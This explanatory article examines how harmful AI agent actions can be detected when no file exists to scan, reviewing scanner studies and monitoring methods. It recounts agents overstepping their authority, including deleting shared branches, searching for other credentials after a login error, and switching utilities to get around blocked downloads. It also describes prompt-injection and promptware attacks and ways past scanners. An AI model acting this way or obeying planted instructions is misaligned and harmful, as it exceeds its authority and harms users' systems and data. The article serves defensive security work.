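# Detecting harmful AI agent behaviour when there is no artifact to scan

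## What does it mean for an agent's harmful plan to have no artifact?

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps by calling tools, such as a command line, a web browser or an email account, and reading what they return. Organisations use agents to write software, query databases and handle correspondence, usually with credentials that give them access to real systems. With that access, an agent can delete shared data or send a confidential file to an outsider, because an attacker has misled it or because it has misjudged what its user wanted. Many of the tools that security teams use against such harm were developed from tools for fighting malicious software, or malware.

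Much of malware detection starts from an artifact, a stored object that someone can inspect before it runs. Scanners, for example, match files against fingerprints of known malware. The first antivirus program also had a definite object to act on. Turner (2026), in *Brainworm*, a post for the security vendor Origin, traces that program back to Creeper, which Bob Thomas released in 1971 on ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet. Ray Tomlinson wrote a version of Creeper that copied itself from machine to machine, and then wrote Reaper to delete it.

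An agent's harmful plan may have no artifact behind it. The model composes the plan while it works, from the task, the files it has read and its own earlier steps. Until the agent acts, the plan exists only in runtime state, which consists of the text the model is working from and its activations (the numbers it computes internally while processing that text). "Plan" is a loose term here, because often there is no complete sequence of steps, only a next step and whatever in the model makes the later ones likely.

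### The agent loop

An agent consists of a model and a harness. The model by itself can only take in text and produce text. The harness is the ordinary software around it. Raschka's *Components of A Coding Agent* describes the harness as a scaffold that manages context, tool use, prompts, state and control flow.

In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, Bolin (2026) explains how the model and the harness work together in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness assembles a prompt from standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call, which is a request for the harness to do something, such as list the files in a folder. The harness carries out the call, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model returns a message without a tool call.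 One user request can set off hundreds of rounds.

Anthropic's documentation for its agent software gives an example in which a user asks the agent to fix the failing tests in one file. The model first requests a test run, and the harness returns three failures. The model then asks to read the code and its tests. In the third round, it requests an edit and a second test run, which passes. The model wrote that edit in response to files it had just read, so nobody could have inspected it before the third round, and a harmful command can arise in the same way.

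Malware, by contrast, contains instructions that its author wrote ahead of time, and the computer executes them. Even a malicious program that fetches new instructions from a remote server contains stored code to fetch them. An agent has stored parts too. The harness is a program, and the model's weights, the numbers fixed by training, are a file. But the agent uses the same harness and weights when it does its job well.

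In *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)*, a proposed specification for systems that check agents' actions, Errico (2026) argues that code review, static analysis and traditional testing cannot verify how an agent will behave. Errico gives three reasons. The same input can produce different outputs on different runs. The reasoning between input and action cannot be verified. And behaviour emerges from the weights, instructions, user's messages, retrieved documents and tool results together, so inspecting any one of them is not enough to determine it. The argument is based on how the systems work, not on measurements, and it leaves open how much a scan of the individual parts can still detect.

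A plan that spans several rounds has to persist between them. In Codex, the harness resends the whole history with every request, so anything the model carries forward is in that history, which contains the user's messages, the tool calls, their results and an encrypted copy of the model's reasoning. The history and the standing instructions make up the context window, which is all the text the model can read at a given step. Some of the plan may be written there in plain words, since Codex offers the model a tool for keeping a task list. But the model writes that list during the run, and it may not include every step the model takes.

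The harness also compacts the history when it grows too long, replacing older messages with a shorter version. Anthropic warns that specific instructions from early in a conversation may be lost this way, so a limit the user set at the start can disappear from the context while the agent keeps working. In Codex, the shortened version includes an encrypted item that the user cannot read, which preserves the model's understanding of the conversation.

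### Who can inspect what

The table lists the material that exists at each stage of an agent's work and who can access it. In the table, a skill is a package of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads to learn a task. A memory file contains notes and standing instructions that the harness loads into the context in every session.

| Material | When it exists | Model's developer | Organisation running the agent | Third party affected |
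|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Before the run | Yes | Only if the developer releases them | Only if the developer releases them |
| Skill and memory files | Before the run; memory may change during it | Only the parts that enter the context of a model it hosts | Yes | No |
| Context window | During the run | Yes, if it hosts the model | Yes, if it runs the harness; otherwise what the vendor exposes | No |
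| Reasoning text | During the run | Yes, if it hosts the model | A summary or nothing from the main closed models; all of it if the organisation hosts the model | No |
| Activations | During each model call | Yes, if it hosts the model | Only if it hosts the model | No |
| Tool calls | Just before each action | Yes, if it hosts the model | Yes, if it runs the harness | Only requests that reach its own systems |
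| Effects | After each action | Only what tool results report back | Yes, on its own systems | Yes, on its own systems |

The row for reasoning text covers the chain of thought that many current models write before they answer, which seems a natural place to look for a plan. According to Anthropic's developer documentation page *Thinking*, no setting returns the raw chain of thought. Customers can get either a summary written by a different model or an empty field, which is the default on most of the company's recent models. Anthropic returns the full reasoning only in encrypted form. The customer sends it back with the next request, and Anthropic's servers decrypt it. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* explains that users get the reasoning only as a summary, for safety.

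So the organisation whose systems are at risk often has less evidence about the plan than the company that hosts the model. The host may not keep everything it can see. Bolin writes that when customers choose zero data retention, OpenAI stores a decryption key but not the data. Whether reasoning text and activations are good evidence of a plan is a separate question.

What an organisation can see also depends on where it places its monitor. Errico compares four positions, and the first three require control of the network, the code or the host machine respectively. A gateway, a server between the agent and its tools, gives a structured view of every request it handles. However, it lacks the user's original request unless the agent's software sends it along, and shell commands and direct database connections bypass it. Code inside the agent's own software gives the fullest view, including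 the original request, the conversation and the contents of memory, but a bug or a badly integrated tool can route around it. A monitor in the operating system's kernel is the hardest of these to evade. It records that a process opened a file or a network connection, but not why, and it cannot read encrypted traffic, so it can't easily distinguish an outgoing customer list from harmless data.

For an agent that runs entirely on a vendor's servers, the organisation depends on what the vendor chooses to expose. Errico, an independent researcher, based the comparison on reasoning, not tests. Errico also says code inside the agent's software can access reasoning traces, but this is true only where the model's host returns them.

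For most organisations, the tool call is the earliest point at which a specific harmful step is written down. Anthropic's agent software lets the operator attach a hook, which is code that runs before a tool call takes effect and can reject it. A third party, such as a company whose server an outside agent is probing, cannot check a tool call before it runs. It can examine the requests that arrive, but the instruction or reasoning that produced them is on someone else's machines.

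### Four causes of harmful action

How much evidence of a harmful plan exists before an agent acts depends on why the agent goes wrong. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an automatic check on its coding agent's actions, which the company built partly because users were approving 93% of permission requests. The threat model covers four causes of harmful actions: overeager behaviour, honest mistakes, prompt injection and a misaligned model.

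An overeager agent understands the user's goal and is trying to help, but goes beyond what the user authorised. Anthropic keeps an internal log of such cases. In one, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a codebase). The agent listed the branches on the shared server and issued a command to delete those matching a pattern it had written, though the user may have meant only the copies on the local machine. In another, an agent hit a login error partway through a task and began searching configuration files for other credentials.

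A scanner that read every stored object before either run would have found a harmless request, an ordinary codebase and the same model everyone else was using. Anthropic notes that overeager actions come with no hostile reasoning and look like sensible problem-solving carried too far, so checking the model's reasoning might not have helped much either.

Honest mistakes leave just as little to scan. The agent misjudges what its action will affect, for instance by mistaking a shared resource for a test copy. At most, something in its environment is misleading, such as a badly named database, but a bad name contains no sign of an attack for a scanner to detect.

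Errico describes a slower kind of failure, intent drift, with an invented example. A user asks an agent for help preparing for a client meeting. The agent looks up the client's account, searches their emails, notices a mention of a competitor's prices, searches for data on the competitor, finds a market analysis and ends up accessing confidential strategy documents. Each step has a plausible justification. None of the documents contains a malicious instruction, and there is no obvious point where a harmful plan began.

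In Anthropic's scheme, a misaligned model pursues a goal of its own. Before the agent incidents of July 2026, the company wrote that it did not currently see this in practice. The model's weights are an artifact of a sort, since they must contain whatever disposes it to pursue the goal. But they are an enormous array of numbers, and nobody can find a goal by reading them the way an analyst reads a suspicious script.

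Prompt injection is the last cause, and the only one that reliably involves text somebody wrote beforehand. An attacker plants instructions in a file, a web page or a tool's output, and the agent follows them as though they came from its user. The attack works because a language model takes in everything as one sequence of tokens, which are small units of text. *The Promptware Kill Chain*, an essay for general readers on Schneier on Security, says that no architectural boundary separates trusted instructions from untrusted data. Codex labels each item in its prompt with a role, and the roles have an order of priority, but it relies on the model to follow that order.

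Having an artifact is a matter of degree. An instruction planted in a memory file is on the organisation's own disk before the session starts, so a scanner can read it. An instruction planted on a web page is also stored text, but it is on someone else's server and reaches the organisation only when the agent fetches the page. An attacker can go further and plant only an instruction to fetch orders from the internet, so that the harmful part arrives during the session.

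Finding the text may not be enough, either. Errico gives the example of a false entry in an agent's memory, worded as a user preference, that makes the agent copy an outside address on every email with financial data "for compliance purposes". A scanner could read that entry, but to identify it as malicious, it would also need information showing that the user had never asked for it.

An agent can also create an artifact after it has formed a plan. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) describes how an adversarial input can alter a model's reasoning, how the resulting decision can change the agent's memory or an outside system, and how the agent may later read that changed state back in. A plan that began as runtime state is then stored in a file for the next session. Baek and colleagues reviewed 66 studies and looked closely at 22 that had released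 code, data or attack prompts. Most of the evidence in those 22 concerns attacks on prompts and reasoning, memory or tools, mainly with a single agent. Persistent and long-running threats get less attention, so there is less evidence about plans that outlast one session.

Anthropic blocks the action whichever of the four causes produced it. It tuned its check to overeager behaviour and honest mistakes because it had examples of both from internal testing. Scanning beforehand also helps least with those two causes.

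### Promptware

An attack can consist entirely of ordinary language and still do most of what malware does. In *The Promptware Kill Chain*, Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026) define promptware as prompts, whether text, image or audio, that an attacker engineers to behave like malware by abusing an application's context, permissions and functions. They exclude conventional exploits such as buffer overflows, even against software that contains a language model, because those exploits do not work through the model.

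Prompt injection and SQL injection both exploit a failure to keep instructions apart from data. In SQL injection, an attacker slips database commands into a field meant for data. Security engineers have often compared the two, but Brodt and colleagues argue that the comparison understates the threat from prompt injection. A database engine executes SQL with the same result each time, and the damage is mostly confined to the database, whereas a language model's response to promptware varies between runs and the damage extends to whatever the application has permission to do. Promptware also has no fixed grammar to search for, since an attacker can word the same request in countless ways or hide it in an image.

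Brodt and colleagues divide a promptware attack into seven stages, though not every attack includes them all. The attacker gets a malicious prompt into the model's context, overcomes the model's trained refusals (jailbreaking), surveys what the application can reach, establishes a lasting presence in its memory, sends it further instructions, spreads to other systems and finally does the harm. The survey stage, reconnaissance, is the most relevant to the question of artifacts. Attackers ordinarily scout a target before they break in, but in promptware the planted prompt gets the victim's own model to do the scouting afterwards, so the attacker need not know in advance which tools or files are there. Someone who recovered the prompt would then have the attacker's aim but not the steps, because the model worked those out during the attack.

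Schneier on Security recounts a demonstration in which researchers put a malicious prompt in the title of a Google Calendar invitation. When the user asked about upcoming meetings, the assistant read the title, later opened Zoom and covertly streamed video of the user. In another demonstration, a prompt in an email made an email assistant copy the prompt into new messages, which spread the infection when they were sent. Both prompts were stored in a calendar or an inbox, where a scanner could in principle have found them.

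It is hard to say how common the longer attacks are. Brodt and colleagues examined 36 prominent studies and real incidents involving production systems. They report at least 21 attacks that pass through four or more stages in their abstract, but at least 15 in their introduction. Either figure shows that such attacks are feasible, but not how frequent they are, because the sample consists of prominent cases and includes researchers' demonstrations.

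In March 2026, the security vendor Origin demonstrated an extreme case called Brainworm. A memory file written in plain language made coding agents such as Claude Code report to a remote server and carry out orders from it, with no malicious program or script on the machine. Turner, who built Brainworm, calls it primitive, loud and visible, and says that Claude's safety guardrails catch it in some contexts.

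Turner argues that most existing defences are irrelevant to such an attack because they assume that malicious code is running on the machine. He also thinks monitoring the memory files would be infeasible. He sees no practical way to write rules for natural language beyond simple patterns, and knowing which program changed a file proves little when even a text editor may include an AI assistant. The demonstration doesn't fully support his argument, since the instructions were in a file on disk and the agent's contact with the server was visible on the user's screen. But it does show that a scanner looking only for malicious code would have found none.

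### Counting a detector's mistakes

Any detector, whether it reads files or judges actions, can make two kinds of error. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases it flags, and the false-negative rate is the share of harmful cases it misses. Some studies instead report recall, the share of harmful cases caught, which is one minus the false-negative rate. Anthropic notes that the two error rates trade off in practice, because a detector that flags more readily misses fewer harmful cases but interrupts more harmless ones.

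Both rates need to be read alongside the number of cases they apply to, because even a low false-positive rate can produce mostly false alarms when harmful actions are rare. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 tool calls, two of which are harmful, and a detector has a false-positive rate of 1% and a false-negative rate of 50%. The detector will raise about one true alarm and ten false ones that an operator has to dismiss.

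The lack of an artifact makes the false-negative rate especially hard to measure. A malware laboratory can collect malicious files and run a new scanner over thousands of them, while an overeager action has to happen, or nearly happen, in a real session before anyone can capture and label it. Anthropic's test set of real cases contained 52 actions, so each missed action adds about two percentage points to the measured rate.

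## What can static scanning still find?

The harness, the skill and memory files and the model's weights shape an agent's plan and exist before the agent starts work. Static scanning means inspecting such artifacts without running them. It can find malicious code and, increasingly, malicious instructions. It is less reliable at detecting attacks that look like normal work, and it can't cover anything that reaches the agent after the scan.

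### Signatures, rules and reading

The oldest method uses signatures, which identify content that analysts already know to be malicious. A signature may be a distinctive sequence of bytes or a hash, which is a short code computed from a file. The code changes if any part of the file does. Signatures work well on a known malicious program bundled with a skill, but poorly on instructions, because an attacker can reword a request so that it no longer matches.

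Pattern rules are more flexible, since a rule might flag any command that downloads a script and immediately runs it, whatever the script is. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (Yang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes a rule-based scanner, skillscan-security, that looks for combinations, such as code that reads a secret and also contacts the network. It checks instructions for known phrases and for words such as "ignore" and "instructions" appearing together.

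How well static scanning works depends on the attack. In *SkillsMetric*, Chen and Ji (2026) built a five-stage static scanner and tested it on 2,266 skills covering 16 types of attack. It detected 93% of the skills that stole data but only 42% of those that manipulated the agent in ordinary language. It detected none of the skills that destroyed data on the host machine with common shell commands, since legitimate skills use the same commands.

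The newest scanners have a language model read the skill, so they can compare what it claims to do with what its instructions and code would make an agent do. Yang and colleagues measured the difference this makes on a test set whose attacks are written mostly as plain instructions. With rules alone, Cisco's skill-scanner caught 7.5% of the malicious skills and NVIDIA's SkillSpector caught 11.8%. With their language-model stages on, they caught 96.8% and 64.5%.

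All of these methods can also be applied to memory files, and SkillSpector has rules for instructions meant to poison an agent's memory. But an agent can rewrite its memory while it works, so a scan may be out of date by the next session. Some poisoned entries also look like ordinary preferences, as in Errico's example of the outside address copied on financial emails. The error rates Yang and colleagues reported are for skills and may not carry over to memory files.

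A scanner that reads for meaning avoids Turner's objection to writing rules for natural language, because it doesn't need a rule for every wording. *Intent‑Aware Static Inspection for Agent and Skill Packages* (2026), by nirwandogra, a Microsoft employee, recommends treating a package's instructions as a short specification of behaviour. The reviewer extracts the readable text, summarises in plain language what the agent would do, and checks the summary for riskier actions such as sharing data externally or asking for credentials. The reviewer then examines packages with a broad reach more closely than narrow ones, and records the reasoning.

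The post lists warning signs that a malware scanner would ignore. One is a narrow description attached to instructions to collect much more data than the description implies. Another is language about concealment, such as an instruction not to mention something to the user.

Microsoft tested the method internally for a month on about 400 packages, with one false positive. The post gives this as a rate below 0.0001%, but one in 400 is 0.25%. It doesn't report how many packages were malicious or how many of those the method missed, and a scanner that flagged almost nothing could have produced the same result. The trial therefore supports the claim that reading for meaning need not cause many false alarms, but it doesn't show how many malicious packages the method catches.

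### How often skill scanners are wrong

Yang and colleagues measured both kinds of error. They ran six scanners on 886 malicious and 591 benign skills from seven datasets, after manually checking the labels of skills from public registries. They tested each scanner that used a language model with three different models, so the table gives ranges for those scanners.

| Scanner | Method | Malicious skills caught | Benign skills flagged |
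|---|---|---|---|
| ClawHub-Mod | Rules | 7.4% | 0% |
| skill-scanner (Cisco) | Rules | 36.1% | 12.0% |
| SkillSpector (NVIDIA) | Rules | 52.0% | 17.3% |
| skillscan-security | Rules | 85.1% | 50.4% |
| skill-scanner (Cisco) | Rules and a language model | 88.1–95.1% | 16.6–17.8% |
| SkillSpector (NVIDIA) | Rules and a language model | 68.7–94.2% | 7.0–22.2% |
| AI-Infra-Guard (Tencent) | Language-model agent | 79.8–87.5% | 7.3–13.6% |
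| skill-vetter | Language-model agent | 92.4–94.6% | 6.3–30.8% |

Skill-vetter with Qwen3.6, a small open-weight model, had the best overall result, catching 93.0% of the malicious skills and flagging 6.3% of the benign ones. It would still be hard to use as an automatic block on a large registry. Yang and colleagues cite an earlier survey that confirmed 157 malicious skills among 98,380. At the same error rates, skill-vetter would flag about 146 of those 157, along with roughly 6,200 others. There may be more malicious skills than the survey confirmed, but false alarms would probably still far outnumber true ones.

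The most common cause of false alarms was access to credentials or local files, at 36% of the findings the researchers examined. One scanner blocked a skill for making phone calls because the skill sent its access key to the phone service, which is how the service authenticates customers. Sending the key to someone else would be theft, so the scanner has to determine whose key it is and where it is going.

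The methods missed attacks for different reasons. Rules usually failed to identify the attack at all. Scanners with language models often identified it but let the skill through, either because they rated it as minor or because a later review stage dismissed the finding. These failures made up between 64.3% and 90.4% of their misses. In 92 of skill-vetter's 177 misses across the three models, it recognised the malicious instructions but dismissed them because the skill contained no code to carry them out, which is a serious mistake when the agent can write the code itself.

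Some of these errors can be fixed. Yang and colleagues rewrote skill-vetter's prompt to address the causes they had found, and its combined accuracy score improved in eight of nine tests on skills they had not used before. With GPT-5.4 on one set of 300 skills, the average number of false alarms among the 150 benign skills fell from 66 to 9.

Inconsistency may be harder to fix. The researchers ran the language-model scanners three times with identical settings. On one set of skills from public registries, AI-Infra-Guard changed its verdict on 64.3% of the skills and SkillSpector on 57.4%. Their overall scores varied much less, because the changes partly cancelled out. Someone deciding whether to install a skill could therefore get a different answer by scanning it again.

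Error rates also vary between studies of the same scanner. Yang and colleagues ran Cisco's scanner without a language model and found that it caught 36.1% of malicious skills. *MaliciousSkillBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reported that it caught 2.5%, with false alarms on 1.1% of benign skills. *The Devil Wears Markdown* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) reported 91%, with false alarms on 33 of 60 benign skills. Each study used different test skills and scanned different material. Wang and colleagues gave the scanner only each skill's main instruction text, while Yang and colleagues scanned whole packages. A buyer who compared two scanners using figures from separate studies could easily pick the worse one.

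Wang and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on the words in labelled skills. The best one flagged 9.4% of benign skills when the training and test skills came from the same sources. On new sources, it still caught 95.6% of malicious skills but flagged 62.4% of benign ones, probably in large part because their writing style was unfamiliar.

### Why scanners disagree on ClawHub

Registries often run several scanners, hoping that one will catch what another misses. The largest public comparison comes from ClawHub, the registry for an AI agent called OpenClaw. Koc, Rivera and colleagues (2026) released the scan results for 67,453 skill versions in *ClawHub Security Signals*. They work for the OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA, which makes one of the scanners.

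That scanner is SkillSpector, which looks for risky instructions and excessive permissions. The other two are VirusTotal, a service that combines the verdicts of about seventy antivirus engines with reputation data on web addresses, and ClawHub's own static analysis, which looks for dangerous patterns in code and text. Koc and colleagues counted a result as positive if the scanner rated the skill suspicious or malicious. SkillSpector was positive on 48.71% of the skills, VirusTotal on 7.75% and static analysis on 6.57%.

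The highest overlap between any two scanners was 10.4%, measured as the number of skills both flagged divided by the number at least one of them flagged. Only 468 skills, or 0.69% of all skills, were flagged by all three scanners. Of the skills flagged at least once, 81.9% were flagged by only one scanner.

The overlap figures understate agreement for the pairs that include SkillSpector. It flagged so many skills that its overlap with VirusTotal could not have exceeded 15.9%, even if it had flagged every skill that VirusTotal did. The actual overlap was 9.4%. The published counts imply that SkillSpector flagged about 63% of the skills VirusTotal flagged, compared with about 49% expected by chance. VirusTotal and static analysis flagged similar numbers of skills, so they could have overlapped almost completely, but their overlap was only 6.5%.

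None of these figures is an error rate, because the researchers did not know which skills were actually malicious. If all three scanners were checking for the same thing, every disagreement would mean that at least one was wrong, but would not show which. Agreement would not prove the scanners right either, since two with the same weakness would miss the same attacks.

The scanners check for different things, so a virus scanner and a permissions checker could both be perfect and never flag the same skill. Koc and colleagues give the example of a skill that copies a user's meeting notes to local files using the login already on the computer. SkillSpector gave it the maximum risk score of 100, while the registry's final verdict was clean. The researchers consider both results correct, because the skill handles sensitive data but does so openly and for its stated purpose. OpenClaw shows users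 SkillSpector's findings as advice and doesn't block a skill based on them alone.

Using ClawHub's final verdicts to measure the scanners' accuracy would be partly circular, because a language model (GPT-5.5 in 99.6% of cases) produces them after reading the scanners' results along with information about the publisher and the skill's history. The verdicts still suggest that the scanners specialise. Of the 206 skills with a malicious verdict, VirusTotal had flagged 150 and SkillSpector 14. Of the 25,504 with a suspicious verdict, SkillSpector had flagged 75.3% and VirusTotal 12.7%. In 50 of the malicious cases, no scanner had flagged anything, and the verdict rested on other information. Koc and colleagues conclude that a registry should combine scanners rather than let any single one decide, which seems right even without knowing how accurate each scanner is.

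### Malicious skills that stayed available

Unit 42, the research team of the security vendor Palo Alto Networks, found five malicious skills on ClawHub between February and May 2026. Users could still download them, even though ClawHub was screening skills with VirusTotal and its own review system. OpenClaw deleted them after Unit 42 reported them. Unit 42 doesn't say how many skills it examined, so its finding can't be used to estimate how often malicious skills got through.

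Existing methods could have caught at least three of the five skills. Two were disguised as assistants for financial traders, with instructions that the agent had to complete a setup step first. That step led to a page on a text-sharing site with a command that installed a program for stealing data from Macs. More than 300 skills in an earlier campaign had used the same structure, yet ClawHub's review passed one of the two and returned no verdict on the other. The attackers could also change the command on the outside page without changing the skill.

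Another skill hid its payload in a text file padded with 22 megabytes of filler. Many scanners skip very large files to save time, and VirusTotal returned a clean result. Yang and colleagues saw a related weakness in Cisco's scanner. Neither of its stages detected the attack in 66 cases, and in 39 of those the instructions had been too long for the language model to receive. Blocking every skill that a scanner can't fully read would close this gap but add false alarms. Cisco's scanner already has a rule of this kind, which blocks some harmless skills.

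A fourth skill had many agents pool cryptocurrency in its operator's wallet. The operator bought a new token at the lowest price before giving any to the agents, and could then sell at a profit when outside buyers mistook the agents' activity for real demand. The skill's written instructions guided the agents through the scheme, but a scanner would have had to recognise it as financial fraud, and none of the steps in such a fraud has to look like an attack on a computer.

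### Scanning model files

An organisation that downloads a model to run on its own machines can also scan the model file. Scanners mainly look for code hidden in the file. Many models have been distributed in pickle, a Python format that can store instructions for rebuilding an object as well as the object's data. Those instructions can call almost any function, so just loading a malicious file can run a program the attacker chose. A scanner can list the functions the file would call and flag any that loading a model shouldn't require, such as one that opens a command line. Newer formats such as safetensors avoid the problem by storing only the model's numbers and a description of how they are arranged.

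Static scanning can detect tampering when there is a trusted copy to compare with. If the developer publishes a hash or a digital signature for the weights, anyone can check that the downloaded file matches. This check shows whether the file has changed, but not whether the original was safe, and it doesn't help with a model that someone has retrained and published under a new name.

Checking that a model file loads safely and matches the developer's copy exactly does not show what the model will plan. The same weights can produce a harmless plan in one session and a plan that deletes the wrong database in another.

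### The limit on any perfect detector

Even for ordinary programs, a perfect scanner is impossible. Fred Cohen proved this for viruses, which are programs that infect other programs, in *Cure of Computer Viruses* (1984). Suppose a procedure D could correctly decide whether any given program is a virus. A programmer could then write a program P that runs D on P itself. P infects other programs if D answers "not a virus" and does nothing if D answers "virus". Either answer is wrong, so D cannot exist.

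In 1951, Henry Gordon Rice proved a more general theorem about semantic properties, which describe what a program does rather than how its text is written. A scanner can search a program's text for the word "delete", but whether the program will delete a file on some input is a semantic property. Rice proved that if some programs have a given semantic property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property.

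These results rule out only a detector that always finishes and is always right about every possible program. They don't imply any particular error rate on the programs people actually write. A scanner can still recognise known malware, prove some programs safe or answer "unknown" when it can't decide. It can also err in a chosen direction, for instance by flagging everything it can't prove harmless. Evans (2017) concludes in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* that security researchers should redefine the problem and look for methods that work well in practice.

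For agents, the theorems matter less than the number of possible inputs. An agent is a specific program on a computer with limited memory, so the theorems don't rule out a correct verdict about it. In principle, someone could test it on every text it might receive. But a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10<sup>50</sup> possible ten-token inputs, and agents routinely work with many thousands of tokens. Testers can only try a tiny fraction of these inputs.

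### When the deciding input arrives after the scan

Agents are also hard to scan because the text that determines what they will do often doesn't exist yet. Errico lists the inputs that shape an agent's behaviour, and a scanner can inspect only the stored ones before the run. With an ordinary program, an analyst can trace the stored code that handles later input, but new text can become an agent's instructions.

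The fifth skill that Unit 42 found, money-radar, took advantage of this. It claimed to help users in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore compare banks, brokers and cryptocurrency exchanges. Each time it ran, it fetched a list of about 60 products from its publisher's server and told the agent to use the links in that list, which earned the publisher a commission. The publisher could change the list after installation to control what the agent recommended. A scanner could have flagged the fetch, and the site had a bad record, but no scan at publication could have determined which products the skill would promote a month later.

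An agent may also depart from a skill's documentation when nobody is attacking it. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (Taneja and Weber, 2026) compared the commands in skill documents with those an agent ran. Taneja and Weber work for Pheo, which sells a runtime gate that checks an agent's actions as they happen, so they have a commercial interest in showing that scanning is not enough.

They chose skills that all three ClawHub scanners and the final review had rated clean, taking one per publisher. They gave each document to an agent running Claude Sonnet 5 in a disposable container and asked it to install the skill and confirm that it worked. A classifier from their own product then sorted both the documented commands and the executed ones by type of effect, such as reading credentials or running code from the internet.

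The agent ran 144 commands while following 39 skills. Only two commands appeared word for word in the documentation. Another 92 were rewritten but had a type of effect that did appear there, such as an installation with a version check added in front. The remaining 50 (34.7%) had a type of effect that didn't appear in any of the document's code blocks. These 50 were concentrated in 14 skills.

Taneja and Weber caution that all 50 fell into the classifier's generic category for shell commands, so none was more severe than what the documentation already contained. The classifier also puts any command it doesn't recognise in that category. The researchers had picked documents with at least one more specific type of command, so an agent following such a document could add to the 34.7% merely by running a routine check. The classifier also ignored the prose around the code blocks, which might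 have led a human reader or a language model to expect some of those commands.

A command labelled "generic" may still have been harmful. The classifier labels one command at a time, so it misses a download followed by a separate command that runs the file. The sample also excluded skills that any scanner had flagged, and an attacker would try to make the agent's real actions worse than the documented ones.

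The experiment therefore doesn't show that scanning skill documents misses dangerous behaviour a third of the time. But it is strong evidence against the simpler safeguard of letting an agent run only the exact commands that a reviewer has approved in the documentation. That rule would have rejected 142 of the 144 commands in this test.

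## Can behavioural analysis tell a harmful agent from a working one?

Behavioural analysis examines what a system does while it runs, so it can catch a harmful command that appears in no document. It looks for activity that matches a known attack or departs from the system's normal pattern. Security teams have three established ways of doing this for ordinary programs and human users. They trace which program started which, compare each account's activity with its history, and watch suspect software run in isolation. All three work best when legitimate activity looks different from an attack, but an agent doing its job often looks much like an attacker.

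### Process ancestry

Endpoint detection software runs on each laptop or server and records what the programs there do. Whenever a program starts, the software records the exact command and which program started it. It links these records into a tree, then uses rules to search the tree for patterns that ordinary work rarely produces. A typical rule looks for a word processor starting a command line, because a malicious document can cause that and ordinary writing almost never does. Depending on the rule, the software blocks the action, alerts an analyst or only logs the event.

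Coding agents routinely start command lines, run scripts and download software. *When AI agents look like attackers*, by the security vendor Sophos, uses seven days of telemetry from June 2026 to show which of the company's Windows rules these agents set off. Among the rules that block activity, those against stealing credentials accounted for 56.2% of hits and those against running suspicious code for 28.8%, counted by the number of machines affected. Among the rules that only record activity, the largest groups were evasion (38.5%) and command and control (34.0%), which covers traffic between a compromised machine and its attacker. Sophos doesn't give the number of machines or the share of hits that were false alarms, so the figures show which attacks agents resemble but not the rules' error rate.

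The credential rule that fired most often blocks programs that decrypt login data saved in a browser. In one case, Claude Code was using a browsing skill from GStack, a popular skill pack, and the skill decrypted that data with PowerShell, a Windows command-line tool. Sophos considers this almost certainly harmless because the agent was automating a browser session. It also thinks the rule was right to fire, since a thief would run the same kind of command.

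In another case, Codex tried to download the Python installer from the language's official website using certutil, a Windows utility for managing certificates that attackers often misuse to fetch files. Sophos' software blocked it. Codex tried several variations over the next ten minutes. Three seconds after the last of these, it switched to a different Windows utility that attackers also misuse, and the software blocked that too. Sophos notes that changing tools after a failure used to distinguish a live attacker from a simple script, but harmless agents now do it routinely.

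The podcast episode *How Uber Caught 206 Leaked Credentials With an LLM-Powered Security Stack* (2026) calls the problem a semantic gap. The operating system records the same event whether a developer reads the remote-login settings file while setting up a new computer or an agent obeying a poisoned support ticket reads it to find other machines to enter. The process tree contains neither the ticket nor the user's request.

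Even a close look at the process tree may not show whether an agent's behaviour is harmful. Sophos blocked the coding agent Cursor from writing a script to the Windows startup folder, a common way for malware to survive a reboot. The file's name suggested a link to a file-conversion program, but Sophos could not confirm the script's purpose without seeing its contents.

A vendor can reduce false alarms by adjusting its rules. Sophos did this with a rule, more than five years old, that looked for an odd way of formatting text in PowerShell commands. Attackers had used that formatting as a mild disguise, and agents now produce it unprompted. Exempting a trusted agent and everything it starts would be much riskier, because the exemption would still apply when the agent followed an attacker's instructions.

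Elastic Security Labs' *Hugging Face breach* recommends alerting on outcomes, such as access to credential files, connections to unusual destinations and attempts to survive a reboot. In one case Elastic reviewed, a Cursor session tried to dump decrypted passwords from a Mac's keychain and filter them for particular login tokens. Endpoint controls blocked the dump without needing to establish whether an attacker, the user or the agent's own misjudgement had caused it.

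Process ancestry is still useful for working out which alerts an agent caused. A rule that Elastic publishes collects the identifiers of every AI tool process in the data, finds the other processes that have one of them among their ancestors, and keeps the security alerts those descendants triggered. An analyst can then see that an alert came from an agent's work, even if several command lines and scripts stand between the agent and the suspicious program, but still has to decide whether the work was harmful.

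### Baselines of normal activity

Behavioural analytics compares an account's current activity with its past activity. The software builds a baseline from the systems the account uses, its login times and locations, the data it handles and the administrative changes it makes. It then measures how far new activity departs from that baseline and refers large departures to an analyst. The method can expose a thief using an employee's valid password, because the thief is unlikely to work the way the employee does.

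TechRadar's *Enterprise AI needs a new model for behavioral intelligence*, an opinion piece by a security executive at the analytics vendor Exabeam, explains why a baseline built for a person doesn't suit an agent. An employee active at 3 a.m. may be worth checking, but an agent can legitimately work around the clock and contact dozens of services within seconds as part of one workflow. The piece recommends giving each agent its own baseline, covering the applications it uses, the data it reads or changes and the level of privilege it normally uses. It reports no measurements of how well this works.

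An agent and an employee need separate accounts if the software is to keep a separate baseline for each. When the agent works through the employee's login, the software records their activity as one history. If the agent downloads files in bulk at night, the software may raise an alarm every night, or it may start to treat those downloads as normal for that login. In the second case, a person stealing data through the same login could go unnoticed.

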